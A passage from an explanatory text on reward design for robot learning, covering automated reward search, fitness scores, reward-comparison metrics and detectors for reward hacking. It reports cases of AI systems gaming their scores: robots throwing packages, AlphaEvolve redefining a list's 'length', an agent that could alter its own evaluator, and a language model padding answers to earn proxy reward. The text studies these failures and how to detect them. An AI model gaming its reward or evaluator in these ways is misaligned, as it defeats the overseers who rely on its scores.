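where $x$ is how far the drawer is open in metres. With the drawer shut, this term equals 1, so moving the hand to the handle is a significant part of the reward. At 39 cm, where the fitness score counts the drawer as open, it is worth about 2,400. That is a good way to get a drawer opened, and its normalised score was almost 12, where the expert's reward scores 1. But once the drawer has moved some way, the reward is nearly indifferent to whether the robot pulls it by the handle or gets it open in some other way, and so is the fitness score.

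### Somebody still has to define success

With reward search, people no longer have to write the reward, but they still have to define the fitness score. Ma and colleagues showed how much can depend on that score in an experiment where Eureka trained a simulated humanoid to run and the score measured only forward progress. They compared the best reward from the ordinary Eureka search with one that GPT-4 wrote with the help of a person's comments.

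For the second reward, there was no automatic feedback and only one candidate per round. The person watched the humanoid and described what was wrong in everyday language:

| Round | Comment on the result |
|---|---|
| 1 | It moves in forward squat jumps |
| 2 | Its legs alternate, but it walks like a duck, with its torso very low |
| 3 | It hops along on one foot |
| 4 | The new reward has lost the penalty for a low torso |

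GPT-4 put the penalty back in round 5. (In round 4 it had dropped the term while rewriting the code, so a useful term can disappear without any selection at all.)

The humanoid trained with the final human-guided reward ran at 5.58, 26% slower than the 7.53 reached by the one from the ordinary search. That reward was the fifth of five attempts, while the ordinary search could choose from up to 400. Ma and colleagues showed videos of both humanoids to 20 uninvolved students, and 15 preferred the slower one. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. All 20 judged the same pair of videos, so the result is weak evidence of how often human comments would win on other tasks. For this humanoid, though, the behaviour with the top fitness score wasn't the one most of the students preferred.

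The task was to run "as fast as possible," and the ordinary search did produce a faster humanoid. People who ask for running also expect it to look like running, but the score didn't measure that.

A fitness score is easier to write than a reward in one respect, because no robot learns from it directly and it therefore needs no shaping. But it has to cover everything that matters about the intended task, including how the robot does it. If the reward leaves something out, a low fitness score may reveal the omission, but the search has no further measure to reveal what the fitness score leaves out.

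In the kettle task, the fitness score checks where the spout is but not whether any water comes out. By that score, a reward written by experts had a success rate of 11%, which rose to 91% after one round of changes by Eureka. Neither reward refers to the water or to the tilt of the kettle. The improvement may be real, since a robot has to bring the kettle to the bucket before it can pour, but the score can't show whether it is.

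Adding the missing requirement is often hard. "Pour the water" would be fairly easy, by counting the simulated balls that land in the bucket. A natural way of running is much harder to define. Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026), in *ROOT*, call the difference between what a user wants and what a trained robot does the "behavioural gap", and write it as

$$\Delta_H(r; T) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[d_H(\tau, T)\right]$$

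Here $r$ is the reward, $T$ is the task, $\tau$ is a trajectory of the policy trained on $r$, and $d_H$ is how far the trajectory is from what the person had in mind. A reward search should minimise $d_H$, but $d_H$ exists only as a person's judgement, so the search can't calculate it and needs a substitute.

### Letting a program write the score

Cardenoso and Caarls describe Eureka's fitness function as a human-engineered "oracle", because Eureka can refine a reward but needs people to define good performance. LEARN-Opt uses a language model to define it instead. The model takes a description of the robot and the task, proposes a way to measure success, and writes code to calculate that measure and rank the candidate rewards. It does this three times, and a majority vote among the three programs determines the best candidate.

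Cardenoso and Caarls checked these votes against their own measures of success on 150 sets of candidates. Agreement improved as they increased the number of voting programs to three, and changed little after that. Giving each program more measures of success made agreement worse, so a longer list of criteria doesn't necessarily define the task better.

When LEARN-Opt used the human measures of success instead of its own, its results improved. With the seed used in the search, the ant's average speed rose from 6.27 to 8.12, and the quadcopter's average distance from its target fell from 0.64 to 0.35. This comparison favours the human measures, because Cardenoso and Caarls also used them to judge the results. Still, it suggests that letting a language model define success worsens results, even on simple tasks such as running forward. A person has to notice when the model's definition is wrong,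 which requires much the same judgement as writing one.

Other systems give language models a similar role. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) includes a version of Eureka in which a coding agent builds the evaluator, writes the rewards and compares the candidates. The agent must freeze the interface to the evaluator before the reward search begins. Otherwise, it could raise its results by changing how it measures them. Even with this precaution, the evaluator can still be wrong from the start.

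Experience outside robotics suggests that it is hard to write a score that a search can't exploit. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports on people who used AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program to raise its score, for mathematical research. One user found that the system had created a new type of list and changed what its "length" meant. Users said such exploits were hard to foresee and took a lot of effort to prevent. A second language model checked their set-ups for known problems before each search and caught common exploits, but new ones still often emerged. A reward function in Eureka has less freedom than an AlphaEvolve program, because it can't redefine the quantities in the fitness score and can only influence them through the robot it trains.

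### The case for searching anyway

The realistic alternative to reward search is rewards written by people, which are often worse. Eureka matched or beat expert rewards on 83% of its tasks. Lee and colleagues compared Eureka with human-written rewards on 12 short tabletop tasks for a robot arm, such as picking things up and inserting a peg. Eureka had a substantially higher success rate, and its robots also scored well on a vision-language model's ratings of how well they followed the instructions. On these tasks, a search guided by numbers alone improved the score without obviously making the behaviour worse. Eureka's problems appeared on longer humanoid tasks, including the one with the thrown package. The human-written rewards mostly failed on those tasks too, so careless behaviour is not unique to search.

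DrEureka's results on real robots are stronger evidence, because the reward search had no access to the hardware. The full method's average speed was 1.66 metres per second, 26% higher than the human design's. Averaging over all 16 versions also avoids the bias of picking the best one after the test. The reward doesn't account for the whole gain, since the method also chose the domain randomisation. With the same reward but human-designed randomisation, the robot reached only 1.35 metres per second, about the same as the fully human design. The search still produced a reward that worked about as well as one researchers had spent time developing.

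The results were more mixed on a second task, turning a cube in a robot hand for 20 seconds. The average DrEureka policy turned the cube 4.67 radians, compared with 3.24 for the human design, but held it for 16.3 seconds, while the human design held it for the full 20. The best DrEureka policy turned it 9.39 radians without dropping it. Ma and colleagues knew that the simulator sometimes reported extreme speeds, so before the search they capped the rotation speed that counted towards the fitness score at 0.25 radians per second. Without this cap, the search could have favoured rewards that produced false readings.

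More searching can help a lot when the score measures the right thing. In Cardenoso and Caarls's experiments, the reward from an average search did worse than the hand-written one on all five tasks, for both systems. The best reward from ten searches beat the hand-written one on four of the five, though its advantage is somewhat inflated because they picked it using the same new seeds they used for the reported results. They used a small language model, GPT-4.1-nano, which may explain why the average was so poor. But their conclusion that a single search is unreliable seems sound, and the obvious remedy is to run more searches.

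Reward search arguably puts relatively little pressure on the fitness score, because picking the best of 400 candidates is weak optimisation compared with training a policy for millions of steps. If engineers trained a robot directly on a flawed fitness score and the training worked, the robot would probably exploit the flaw more thoroughly than the winner of a search would.

Training a robot directly on a success-only score often fails. A robot that never delivers a package also never learns to throw one, so a delivery check that wrongly accepts thrown packages does no harm. Reward search finds shaped rewards that make delivery learnable, and some of them make throwing learnable too. The search can therefore expose a flaw in the fitness score that went unnoticed while no robot could earn it.

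### When the gap widens

Any search that selects on a noisy score will tend to overestimate how good its winner is, and the error tends to grow with the number of candidates. The robot's behaviour gets worse only if some behaviour scores higher than the intended one, the candidate rewards make that behaviour learnable, and the search runs long enough to find such a reward. A person who watches the robot can still reject the winner, as most of the students effectively did with the faster humanoid.

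These conditions depend on the task as much as on the search. When the easiest way to score well is also the intended way, a crude fitness score may be enough. Sadikoglu and colleagues gave several reward-writing systems the same short descriptions of how a simulated four-legged robot should move, and measured how well the results matched. One system, Text2Reward, has a language model write reward code, as Eureka does, but lacks Eureka's evolutionary loop. The measure differs between gaits, so the numbers can only be compared within a row.

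| Requested movement | Eureka | Text2Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Trot | 79.6% | 78.1% |
| Pace | 74.9% | 77.5% |
| Canter | 0.8% | 67.8% |
| Sideways crab crawl | 1.8% | 65.2% |
| Forward spider creep | 1.0% | 15.9% |

Eureka did well on the trot and the pace, but failed almost completely on the other three. One possible explanation is that a robot rewarded for moving forward steadily may fall into a trot by itself, but is unlikely to canter or creep like a spider unless something measures those movements. The comparison doesn't settle this, because the systems followed different rules for how many candidates to try and which policy to keep. Eureka also did badly on a task where a simulated two-legged runner had to go as fast as possible, scoring 1.79 against Text2Reward's 7.08. The measure there was speed multiplied by survival, so at least part of Eureka's poor performance came from an ineffective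 search rather than a missing measurement.

An engineer can't easily tell these explanations apart from inside the search. If the fitness score stops rising, the search may be stuck, but if it keeps rising, the robot may be improving or may have found an exploit. In the invented example with a 1% exploit rate, the best stopping point is at about 16 candidates, but finding it requires knowing the exploit rate and the true quality of the exploits, and an engineer who knew those could fix the score instead.

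## Can a bad reward be caught before training?

Knox and colleagues found faults in published driving rewards by adding up each reward over two imagined trips, without any training. A computer can do the same sum for any recorded trajectory in a fraction of a second, while training a policy can take days. An engineer can therefore test a candidate reward on behaviour that people have already judged, and discard it if its scores rank that behaviour differently than people did.

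### Comparing two rankings

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned this kind of test into a number, the trajectory alignment coefficient. A person compares pairs of trajectories and picks the better one in each. A program then computes the return of every trajectory under the candidate reward, using the discount factor planned for training, and checks which trajectory in each pair has the higher return. The coefficient is Kendall's rank correlation between the two sets of preferences, in a version that allows for ties:

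$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. $X_0$ counts the pairs that tie only under the reward, and $Y_0$ counts those that tie only for the person. The result ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for full agreement. Without ties, the formula reduces to $(P - Q)/(P + Q)$, so a reward that agrees with the person on 8 of 10 pairs gets (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. If the reward instead tied the other two pairs, as a delivery check does when it scores a push and a throw the same, it would get 8/√80, or about 0.89.

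People can also compare policies with uncertain results. Muslimani and colleagues give a driving example in which a safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50, which is a sensible order. But a policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes the other 10% has an average return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, while most people would rank it below. The reward ranks the other five of the six pairs correctly, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

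Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the coefficient. Potential-based shaping doesn't change it either, as long as the trajectories in each pair start from the same state. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal in metres. If there is no discounting and the last state's potential is counted as zero, shaping adds the starting distance to a run's total. It therefore adds 8 more points to a run that starts 10 metres away than to one that starts 2 metres away, however badly the robot behaves.

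### Does the coefficient help people choose?

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners in Hungry Thirsty, the grid world where Booth and colleagues had found many invalid rewards. Each participant studied a ranking of 12 trajectories and then chose between two reward functions, four times under each of three conditions. A choice was correct if agents trained on the chosen reward spent more steps without hunger, which was the true measure of performance.

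| Information shown | Correct choices | Reported workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions and ranked trajectories | 65% | 3.19 |
| Also the coefficient of each reward | 93% | 1.96 |
| Also a chart comparing the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

These choices were easier than most that a designer faces. In 11 of the 12 pairs of rewards, agents trained on the worse reward spent fewer than two of 200 steps without hunger, compared with about 30 to 52 for the better one. The participants believed the ranking came from a domain expert, but it followed the true measure. The study is good evidence that the coefficient helps people use a correct ranking, but it doesn't test what happens when the ranking is wrong.

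In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners a harder task: choosing the weights of eight reward terms for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a vehicle has to touch down on a pad. All the participants could see the returns of pairs of trajectories that an expert had judged, and six of them also saw the trajectory alignment coefficient after every change. Policies trained on these six participants' rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference was statistically significant, but in the group of five, one person's reward led to a 99% success rate and the other four led to no successes. One more reward as successful as that one would have doubled the group's average.

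The individual results show how well the coefficient predicts training, though with only 11 rewards:

| Coefficient | Landing success, in order of coefficient |
|---|---|
| 0.24 to 0.42 | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| 0.61 to 0.68 | 0%, 100%, 99%, 0% |
| 0.73 to 0.81 | 17%, 60%, 100%, 99% |

The rewards with the lowest scores did fail, but middle scores were of little use for predicting success. A reward with a coefficient of 0.68 never produced a landing on the pad, while one with 0.62 always did. Both had the same weights for distance, leg contact, crashing and safe landing. The main differences were that the failing reward penalised tilt ten times as heavily and also penalised engine use.

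The reward behind the 17% result paid for a safe landing and nothing else. Such a reward can rank finished runs well but gives a beginner almost nothing to learn from, and the coefficient doesn't measure how learnable a reward is. (The lander may also have collected this reward by landing safely away from the pad.)

### Measuring the distance between rewards

A designer who already had a trusted reward function could compare a candidate with it directly. Comparing the raw numbers would be misleading, because doubling a reward or adding potential-based shaping changes the numbers but leaves the best policies the same. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that researchers therefore use pseudometrics, distance measures that can be zero for two rewards with different values.

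The first of these was EPIC, short for "equivalent-policy invariant comparison", which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. It removes shaping by replacing the reward for each move from state $s$ to state $s'$ with

$$R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\, \bar{m}$$

where $m(s)$ is the average reward for taking a random action in $s$ and ending up in a random state, and $\bar{m}$ is the average of $m$ over random states. Suppose someone adds shaping that gives $s'$ a potential of 10. The robot gains $10\gamma$ on arriving at $s'$, which raises the first term. It loses 10 on leaving, which lowers the second term by $10\gamma$, so the two changes cancel. The third term does the same for $s$, and the last one removes what remains.

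EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a collection of transitions, the individual moves from one state to the next. The distance is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}}$$

which runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones. A correlation of 0.54, like that between the proxy and the true reward in the example with the thrown package, gives a distance of 0.48.

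A small distance comes with a guarantee. If $R_A$ is the trusted reward and $R_B$ the candidate, and $\pi_A^*$ and $\pi_B^*$ are their best policies, then

$$J_A(\pi_A^*) - J_A(\pi_B^*) \leq \frac{16K \lVert R_A \rVert}{1 - \gamma}\, D$$

The left side is the regret, the trusted reward the robot loses by following the best policy for the candidate. $\lVert R_A \rVert$ is the typical size of the trusted reward. $K$ has to be large enough that, at any time step, no transition is more than $K$ times as common under either best policy as it is in the data. With rewards of typical size 1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a distance of 0.01, the regret is at most $16K$. Returns will be around 100, so this bound is reassuring if $K$ is 1 but useless if $K$ is 1,000. If one of the best policies makes a transition that never appears in the data, no value of $K$ is large enough and the bound doesn't apply.

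EPIC's averages include moves that no robot could make. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. A reward learned from data is likely to assign such a move an arbitrary value. Their measure, DARD, uses a model of the environment's physics to average over moves that are at least close to possible. They compared two learned rewards with the true one on Reacher, a simulated robot-arm task. Policies trained on the learned rewards earned 82 and 33 points of true reward. With data from random actions, EPIC wrongly placed the worse reward closer to the true one, at a distance of 0.165 compared with 0.182 for the better reward. DARD ranked them correctly, at 0.064 for the worse reward and 0.050 for the better, but these distances don't show how much worse one policy would be.

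DARD can be unreliable for robots when the simulator uses short time steps and the reward is smooth, such as the negative distance to a goal. Neighbouring moves then earn nearly the same reward, so noise in a learned reward can be larger than the real differences between them.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, argue that neither EPIC nor DARD gives strong enough guarantees. Their own family of measures also cancels differences that average out. If a slippery floor sends a robot left or right with equal probability, paying 1 for either result is equivalent to paying 2 for left and 0 for right. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Whenever $R_2$ scores a policy $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$, the loss under $R_1$ from switching to $\pi_2$ satisfies

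$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \leq U \left(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\right) d(R_1, R_2)$$

where $U$ is a constant for the environment. This covers every pair of policies, including those that training reaches before it finds the best one. There is a matching lower bound, so a large distance means that some switch really would do proportionate harm. The earlier theorem on hackability gives only a yes or no, and the answer is nearly always yes. A small STARC distance limits how bad the hacking can be.

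The proofs assume finitely many states and actions. In small random environments, a standard STARC measure had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD. Estimates for robots are rougher. When Skalse and colleagues tried their measure on Reacher, a shaped copy of the true reward had a distance of 0.90 when it should have been 0. The exact opposite of the true reward had a distance of 1.71, so the measure could still rank rewards.

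All three measures need a reference reward, and a designer who had a good one would usually just train on it. They are most useful in research on reward learning, where experimenters know the true reward and hide it from the learner. They can also show whether a rewritten reward is still equivalent to the old one. When there is no reference, Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping rewards produced by different methods and trusting the larger groups more. That works only if the methods make different mistakes.

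### Letting a rule do the ranking

Ranking trajectories by hand doesn't require a reference reward, but it takes people's time. Twelve trajectories make 66 pairs to compare, and 1,200 make 719,400. A written rule can rank them all at once. For the package robot, the rule might put undamaged deliveries first, then unfinished runs by how far the package still has to go, then damaged packages. EvoNav's first stage ranks stored trajectories by a rule like this.

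A rule, like a fitness score, doesn't have to guide a robot that is just starting to learn. It can also set strict priorities. One line of a rule can specify that any undamaged delivery beats any damaged one, while a weighted sum needs a damage penalty big enough to outweigh everything else the robot could gain.

Zhao and colleagues took EvoNav's rule directly from the measures they would use to judge the finished robots, so no navigation expert had to design it. But the rule also omits whatever those measures omit.

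### The eleventh trajectory

Suppose a package is 5 metres from its target. An invented reward gives 10 points for every metre the package moves towards the target and takes away 1 point for every second until delivery, up to 60 seconds. An engineer tests it on ten recordings of robots that either stand still or push gently:

| Recordings | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Package moves 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 metres in 60 seconds | −60, −50, −40, −30, −20 |
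| Package arrives after 50, 45, 40, 35 or 30 seconds | 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 |

People would rank these runs in the same order, because moving the package further is better, and a faster delivery is better when every push is gentle. The two rankings agree on all 45 pairs, so the coefficient is 1. Training on this reward then produces an eleventh trajectory, in which the robot throws the package, and the package lands on the target after 8 seconds but is broken. This trajectory's reward is 50 − 8 = 42, more than twice that of the best push.

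The ten recordings contain no sign of this problem. A reward with an added penalty or bonus for hard impacts would also have scored 1.

The distance measures fail in the same way when their data leave out the bad behaviour. In the earlier package example, the proxy and the true reward both give 0 for doing nothing and 8 for pushing, so the distance between them is zero over those two behaviours. Including the throw raises the distance to 0.48.

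Gleave and colleagues built a case like this on purpose. In their maze task, a simulated point has to get round a wall to reach a goal. A reward they called Mirage is identical to the true one except near a distant spot, where it pays more than the goal does. They measured its EPIC distance from the true reward using three sets of data, and did the same for a reward learned from preferences:

| | Mirage | Learned from preferences |
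|---|---|---|
| Distance, random actions | 0.017 | 0.069 |
| Distance, expert behaviour | less than 0.001 | 0.100 |
| Distance, mixture of the two | 0.397 | 0.057 |
| True return after training | −30.4 | −5.6 |

With random or expert data alone, Mirage looked like the better reward. Policies trained on it did far worse.

Labelling more trajectories of the same kind wouldn't have solved the problem. Muslimani and colleagues compared coefficients from 12 trajectories with those from 1,200, using 54 reward functions for Hungry Thirsty, and found an average rank correlation of 0.83. This suggests that a small sample can give similar results to a large one. But they drew all the samples in the same way, from partly trained agents, so the comparison can't show how well either sample size would work for behaviour those agents never produce.

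Optimising the coefficient directly has the same limitation. Muslimani and colleagues also developed a method that learns a reward by maximising a smooth version of the coefficient. They prove that, in the limit where the smooth version becomes exact, the method's best solutions are exactly the rewards that order every pair in the data as the expert did, provided the preferences contain no errors and some available reward fits them all. The invented package reward does this on its ten recordings. Skalse and colleagues point out that a test set can only show that a reward is accurate on that kind of data, and that optimising the reward changes the kind of behaviour it has to score.

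### What more varied trajectories can repair

The mixture exposed Mirage because the expert took the point around the wall and the random actions then made it stray from the direct route to the goal. Muslimani and colleagues similarly recommend collecting trajectories that differ in quality and kind, for example from agents partly trained on different rewards.

Random actions are much less useful for a robot with many joints. If a throw takes 20 well-chosen actions in a row, and a random action is suitable one time in ten, a throw will turn up about once in $10^{20}$ attempts. A designer who suspects that the robot might throw the package can script a throw instead and test every candidate reward on it. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but it catches only failures that somebody has thought of.

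Policies trained on earlier candidate rewards are a better source of unexpected behaviour. After every round, the system in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* adds judgements of its newly trained policies to its data, then uses the coefficient to filter the next batch of rewards. If one reward leads to a throw and the judge marks it down, later rewards that favour throwing will score lower. But a training run still has to produce the first throw, and the next reward may have a different fault.

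The coefficient may stay high even when the data include the bad trajectory. Suppose people rank the run with the broken package below all ten ordinary runs. The reward gets all ten new pairs wrong, and its coefficient falls from 1 to (45 − 10)/55 = 0.64, about the same as that of a Lunar Lander reward that led to a 99% success rate. With 100 correctly ranked ordinary runs instead of ten, the bad run would lower the coefficient only to 0.96. Every pair counts equally, but training pushes the robot towards whatever scores highest, so a mistake at the top matters far more than one among the failures. It therefore helps to check which pairs disagree as well as the coefficient. In the Hungry Thirsty study, 73% of participants liked the condition with the chart best, and one said the chart showed exactly which trajectories were out of line.

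Collecting more trajectories also can't correct a bad judgement. A person who sees only video can't tell how hard a gripper is squeezing, and may prefer a robot that squeezes too hard. A reward that matches such judgements will get a high coefficient.

A filter can even make matters slightly worse in a reward search. Suppose 1 candidate in 100 leads to a throw, and the stored trajectories include no throws. If the filter removes 50 of the other 99 candidates because they rank ordinary runs badly, 1 of the remaining 50 leads to a throw, so the rate doubles from 1% to 2%. The filter still saves 50 training runs, and the remaining candidates that don't lead to a throw are probably better than average. But if the search uses those runs to train more candidates, it will produce throws more often than before.

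Gleave and colleagues note that any test that treats a reward as a black box, including training a policy and watching it, gives information only about the transitions it visits. But training tends to visit the transitions with the highest reward, which a fixed set of recordings is likely to lack.

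## Can training data reveal reward hacking?

When a robot learns to throw packages during training, the training program logs its rewards, actions and contact forces. A detector that uses this log can respond to behaviour that nobody thought to include in a test set. But nothing in the log measures hacking directly, so every detector relies on indirect signs.

### A second measure, kept out of the search

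The simplest sign of reward hacking is a proxy reward that keeps rising while another measure of task performance stalls or falls. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual advice to log real task metrics separately from the training reward.

In the clearest demonstration, Sahoo and Shenk (2026, *Better Call Reward*) trained a language model to answer yes-or-no legal questions but rewarded it only for citations, legal jargon and length. They also logged a correctness score (1 for right, −1 for wrong, 0 for no answer) that did not affect training. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the correctness score stayed near zero. On test questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 7%, mainly because the model reached its length limit before answering.

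They summarise the divergence as a "regret gap":

$$\text{gap}_t = (p_t - p_0) - \alpha\,(h_t - h_0)$$

Here $p_t$ is the smoothed proxy reward at time $t$, $h_t$ is the smoothed held-out measure, and $\alpha$ converts units of $h_t$ into units of $p_t$. Suppose a package-delivery robot's reward rises by 2 points for every extra percentage point of undamaged deliveries early in training, so $\alpha = 2$. If the reward has later risen 100 points from its starting value and undamaged deliveries only 20 percentage points, the gap is $100 - 2 \times 20 = 60$. Sahoo and Shenk fit $\alpha$ on the first tenth of training, which assumes that the two measures move together at that stage. This assumption would fail for a robot that hacks its reward from the beginning.

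A rise in reward without a rise in task performance doesn't prove reward hacking. A robot that already delivers every package undamaged can't improve its delivery rate, but it may still earn more reward by moving more smoothly.

The held-out measure must not help to choose the winner of a reward search. In the earlier model of a noisy search, the best of 400 candidates scored 4.20 but had a true quality of 2.10. A second measure with an independent error of the same size would, on average, give this winner its true quality of 2.10. If the search ranks candidates by the sum of the two measures instead, the winner's true quality rises to 2.42, but the second measure now gives it 3.64. The engineers get a better robot but lose their only unbiased estimate of its quality. The same bias can arise less visibly if they adjust the prompt after each look at the held-out measure, or add it to the component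 statistics that a system like Eureka returns to its language model.

Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, suggest reporting how much of a gain survives an independent check:

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{panel}}}{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}$$

$\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ is the improvement between the first and last saved policy on the score used in training. $\Delta_{\text{panel}}$ is the improvement as rated by a panel of judges not used in training. If a delivery check rises from 10% to 90% while the panel's approval rises from 10% to 30%, the ratio $\Delta_{\text{panel}}/\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ is 0.25, so the panel confirms a quarter of the gain. The ratio is unstable when the proxy score has hardly improved. Wan and colleagues found controlled measurements of this kind for language models but none for robots.

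### The Evaluator Stress Test

Engineers often have no second measure to check the proxy against. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, propose changing the situation and scoring again with the same proxy. A real improvement should persist through changes unrelated to the task, while a score that depends on a loophole should drop when the loophole changes.

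For a robot, the test would start with the policy's ordinary proxy score. The tester then makes small changes to things the policy might be exploiting, such as physics parameters, boundary conditions or sensor noise. These changes must leave the true quality of the behaviour the same. The average fall in the score is $\Delta_{\text{exploit}}$. Next, the tester changes things that matter to the goal and leaves the suspect features alone, which gives a second average fall, $\Delta_{\text{task}}$. The test statistic is

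$$G = \frac{\Delta_{\text{exploit}}}{\Delta_{\text{exploit}} + \Delta_{\text{task}} + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A high $G$ means that the score depends more on the suspect features than on the task.

In a made-up example, a robot scores 100 by exploiting a glitch in the simulated contacts. Slightly stiffer contacts cut its score to 40, while a change to the task cuts it only to 80, so $G$ = 60/(60 + 20) = 0.75. A robot that pushes the package properly might also start at 100 but score 90 and 60 after the same changes, so $G$ = 10/(10 + 40) = 0.2. In their language-model experiments, Akter and colleagues made five changes of each kind and used a threshold of 0.6, which would flag the first robot but not the second.

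The reliability of the result depends on the quality of the changes. For text, the suspect features include bullet points and headings, and programs check that each reformatted answer keeps its meaning. When a reformatted answer failed this check, the false-positive rate rose from 6.2% to 18.3%. For robots, the corresponding check is that the altered physics stays within plausible bounds.

Akter and colleagues state that $G$ lies between 0 and 1, but it doesn't when a change raises the score. In their own example of gaming, the first change lowers the score by 0.31 and the second raises it by 0.12, so $G$ is 1.63. If the first change lowered the score by only 0.10, $G$ would be −5, and the answer would pass the test even though its score depended on its format. Their proof that a high $G$ implies a minimum gap between the proxy and the true score requires that the proxy not underrate the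 altered version, an assumption they don't state.

### What the published figures measure

For reinforcement learning, Akter and colleagues report a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7%. Precision is the share of flagged episodes that really are hacking, and recall is the share of hacking episodes that get flagged. The figures come from six detectors:

| Detector | What it looks for | Precision | Recall |
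|---|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Unusual ratio of proxy to true reward | 82% | 87% |
| Proxy optimisation | Weaker correlation between proxy and true reward | 79% | 83% |
| Objective misalignment | Unusual sequences of actions | 78% | 81% |
| Exploitation patterns | Scores far outside the normal range | 75% | 80% |
| Reward tampering | Odd statistics in the reward signal | 72% | 75% |
| Wireheading | Unauthorised access to the reward computation | 81% | 85% |

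None of the six alters the physics or anything else about the situation. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), the first preprint, has the same detectors with the same overall precision and recall, but no stress test. The reinforcement learning results therefore can't show that the stress test works on robots.

The preprint highlights 15,247 training episodes from 15 environments, but experts labelled only 2,156 of them. Each of the other 13,091 counted as hacking if at least three of the six detectors flagged it. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that testing the detectors against their own labels is circular, and they calculate precision and recall only from the expert labels. The published version presents the 2,156 expert-labelled episodes first.

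The detectors that matter most require the true reward. Leaving out either of the top two in the table lowers the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.80 to 0.76, while leaving out any other lowers it by at most 0.013. When Akter and colleagues tried the system on a recreation of the CoastRunners boat race, it flagged the circling boat by comparing points with race completion, so anyone who had logged race completion could have seen the problem without a detector.

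This "true" reward was a formula that people had agreed on. According to the preprint, three researchers and two practitioners proposed an objective for each environment, such as energy efficiency for simulated walkers, and rated the proposals over three rounds until at least 80% approved. Three experts then labelled the episodes. Their agreement was high, at 0.847 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It fell to 0.756 for objective misalignment, where they had to tell a robot with the wrong goal from one that was just clumsy. The experts could also all miss the same fault and still agree.

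Most of the environments are very different from robot training. Five are Atari games, three are grid worlds and three are test cases built to provoke hacking. The closest are HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Hopper and Ant, four simple simulated bodies that learn to move. Detectors fitted to the Atari games had an F1 score of 0.68 on these four, compared with 0.79 for detectors fitted to tasks of the same kind. Another test used a robot that could trade precision for speed, but it was also simulated.

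The language-model experiments did include the stress test, and adding it to the other detectors raised the F1 score from 0.694 to 0.734. On its own, the test caught 76% of format-dependent gaming but only 12% to 18% of exploits that work in any format, such as invented citations. Throwing a package is a similarly stable exploit, because slightly more floor friction won't stop the package from landing on the target.

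### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

Pan and colleagues proposed an earlier approach in 2022, after finding that larger networks could switch abruptly to harmful behaviour. It starts from a policy that people have already checked, which is a small or medium-sized network whose behaviour is acceptable but not optimal.

The detector runs the unknown policy and regularly compares the probabilities that the two policies give to each action in the current state. One of its distance measures is the Hellinger distance, which they define as

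$$H(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \left(\sqrt{P(a)} - \sqrt{Q(a)}\right)^2$$

for a discrete set of actions. It is 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies that never choose the same action. If the trusted policy merges onto the highway with probability 0.9 and stops with probability 0.1, and the unknown policy does the reverse, the distance is 0.4. The detector then takes either the mean or the range of these distances over the run as its anomaly score.

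Pan and colleagues tested this on 74 policies from their traffic and pandemic simulations. Each percentage below is the chance that a randomly chosen bad policy gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would give 50%.

| Task and fault in the proxy | Policies (bad ones) | Mean Jensen-Shannon distance | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
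| Highway merge, misweighting | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Highway merge, scope | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Highway merge, ontological | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, misweighting | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, ontological | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector did badly on at least one task, and an engineer could not know in advance which one to trust. The numbers are also less precise than they look. With seven bad policies and three acceptable ones there are 21 pairs, so 81.0% means the detector ranked 17 of them correctly. One of the researchers labelled the policies by their true reward and left out the ambiguous ones, which probably made the task easier.

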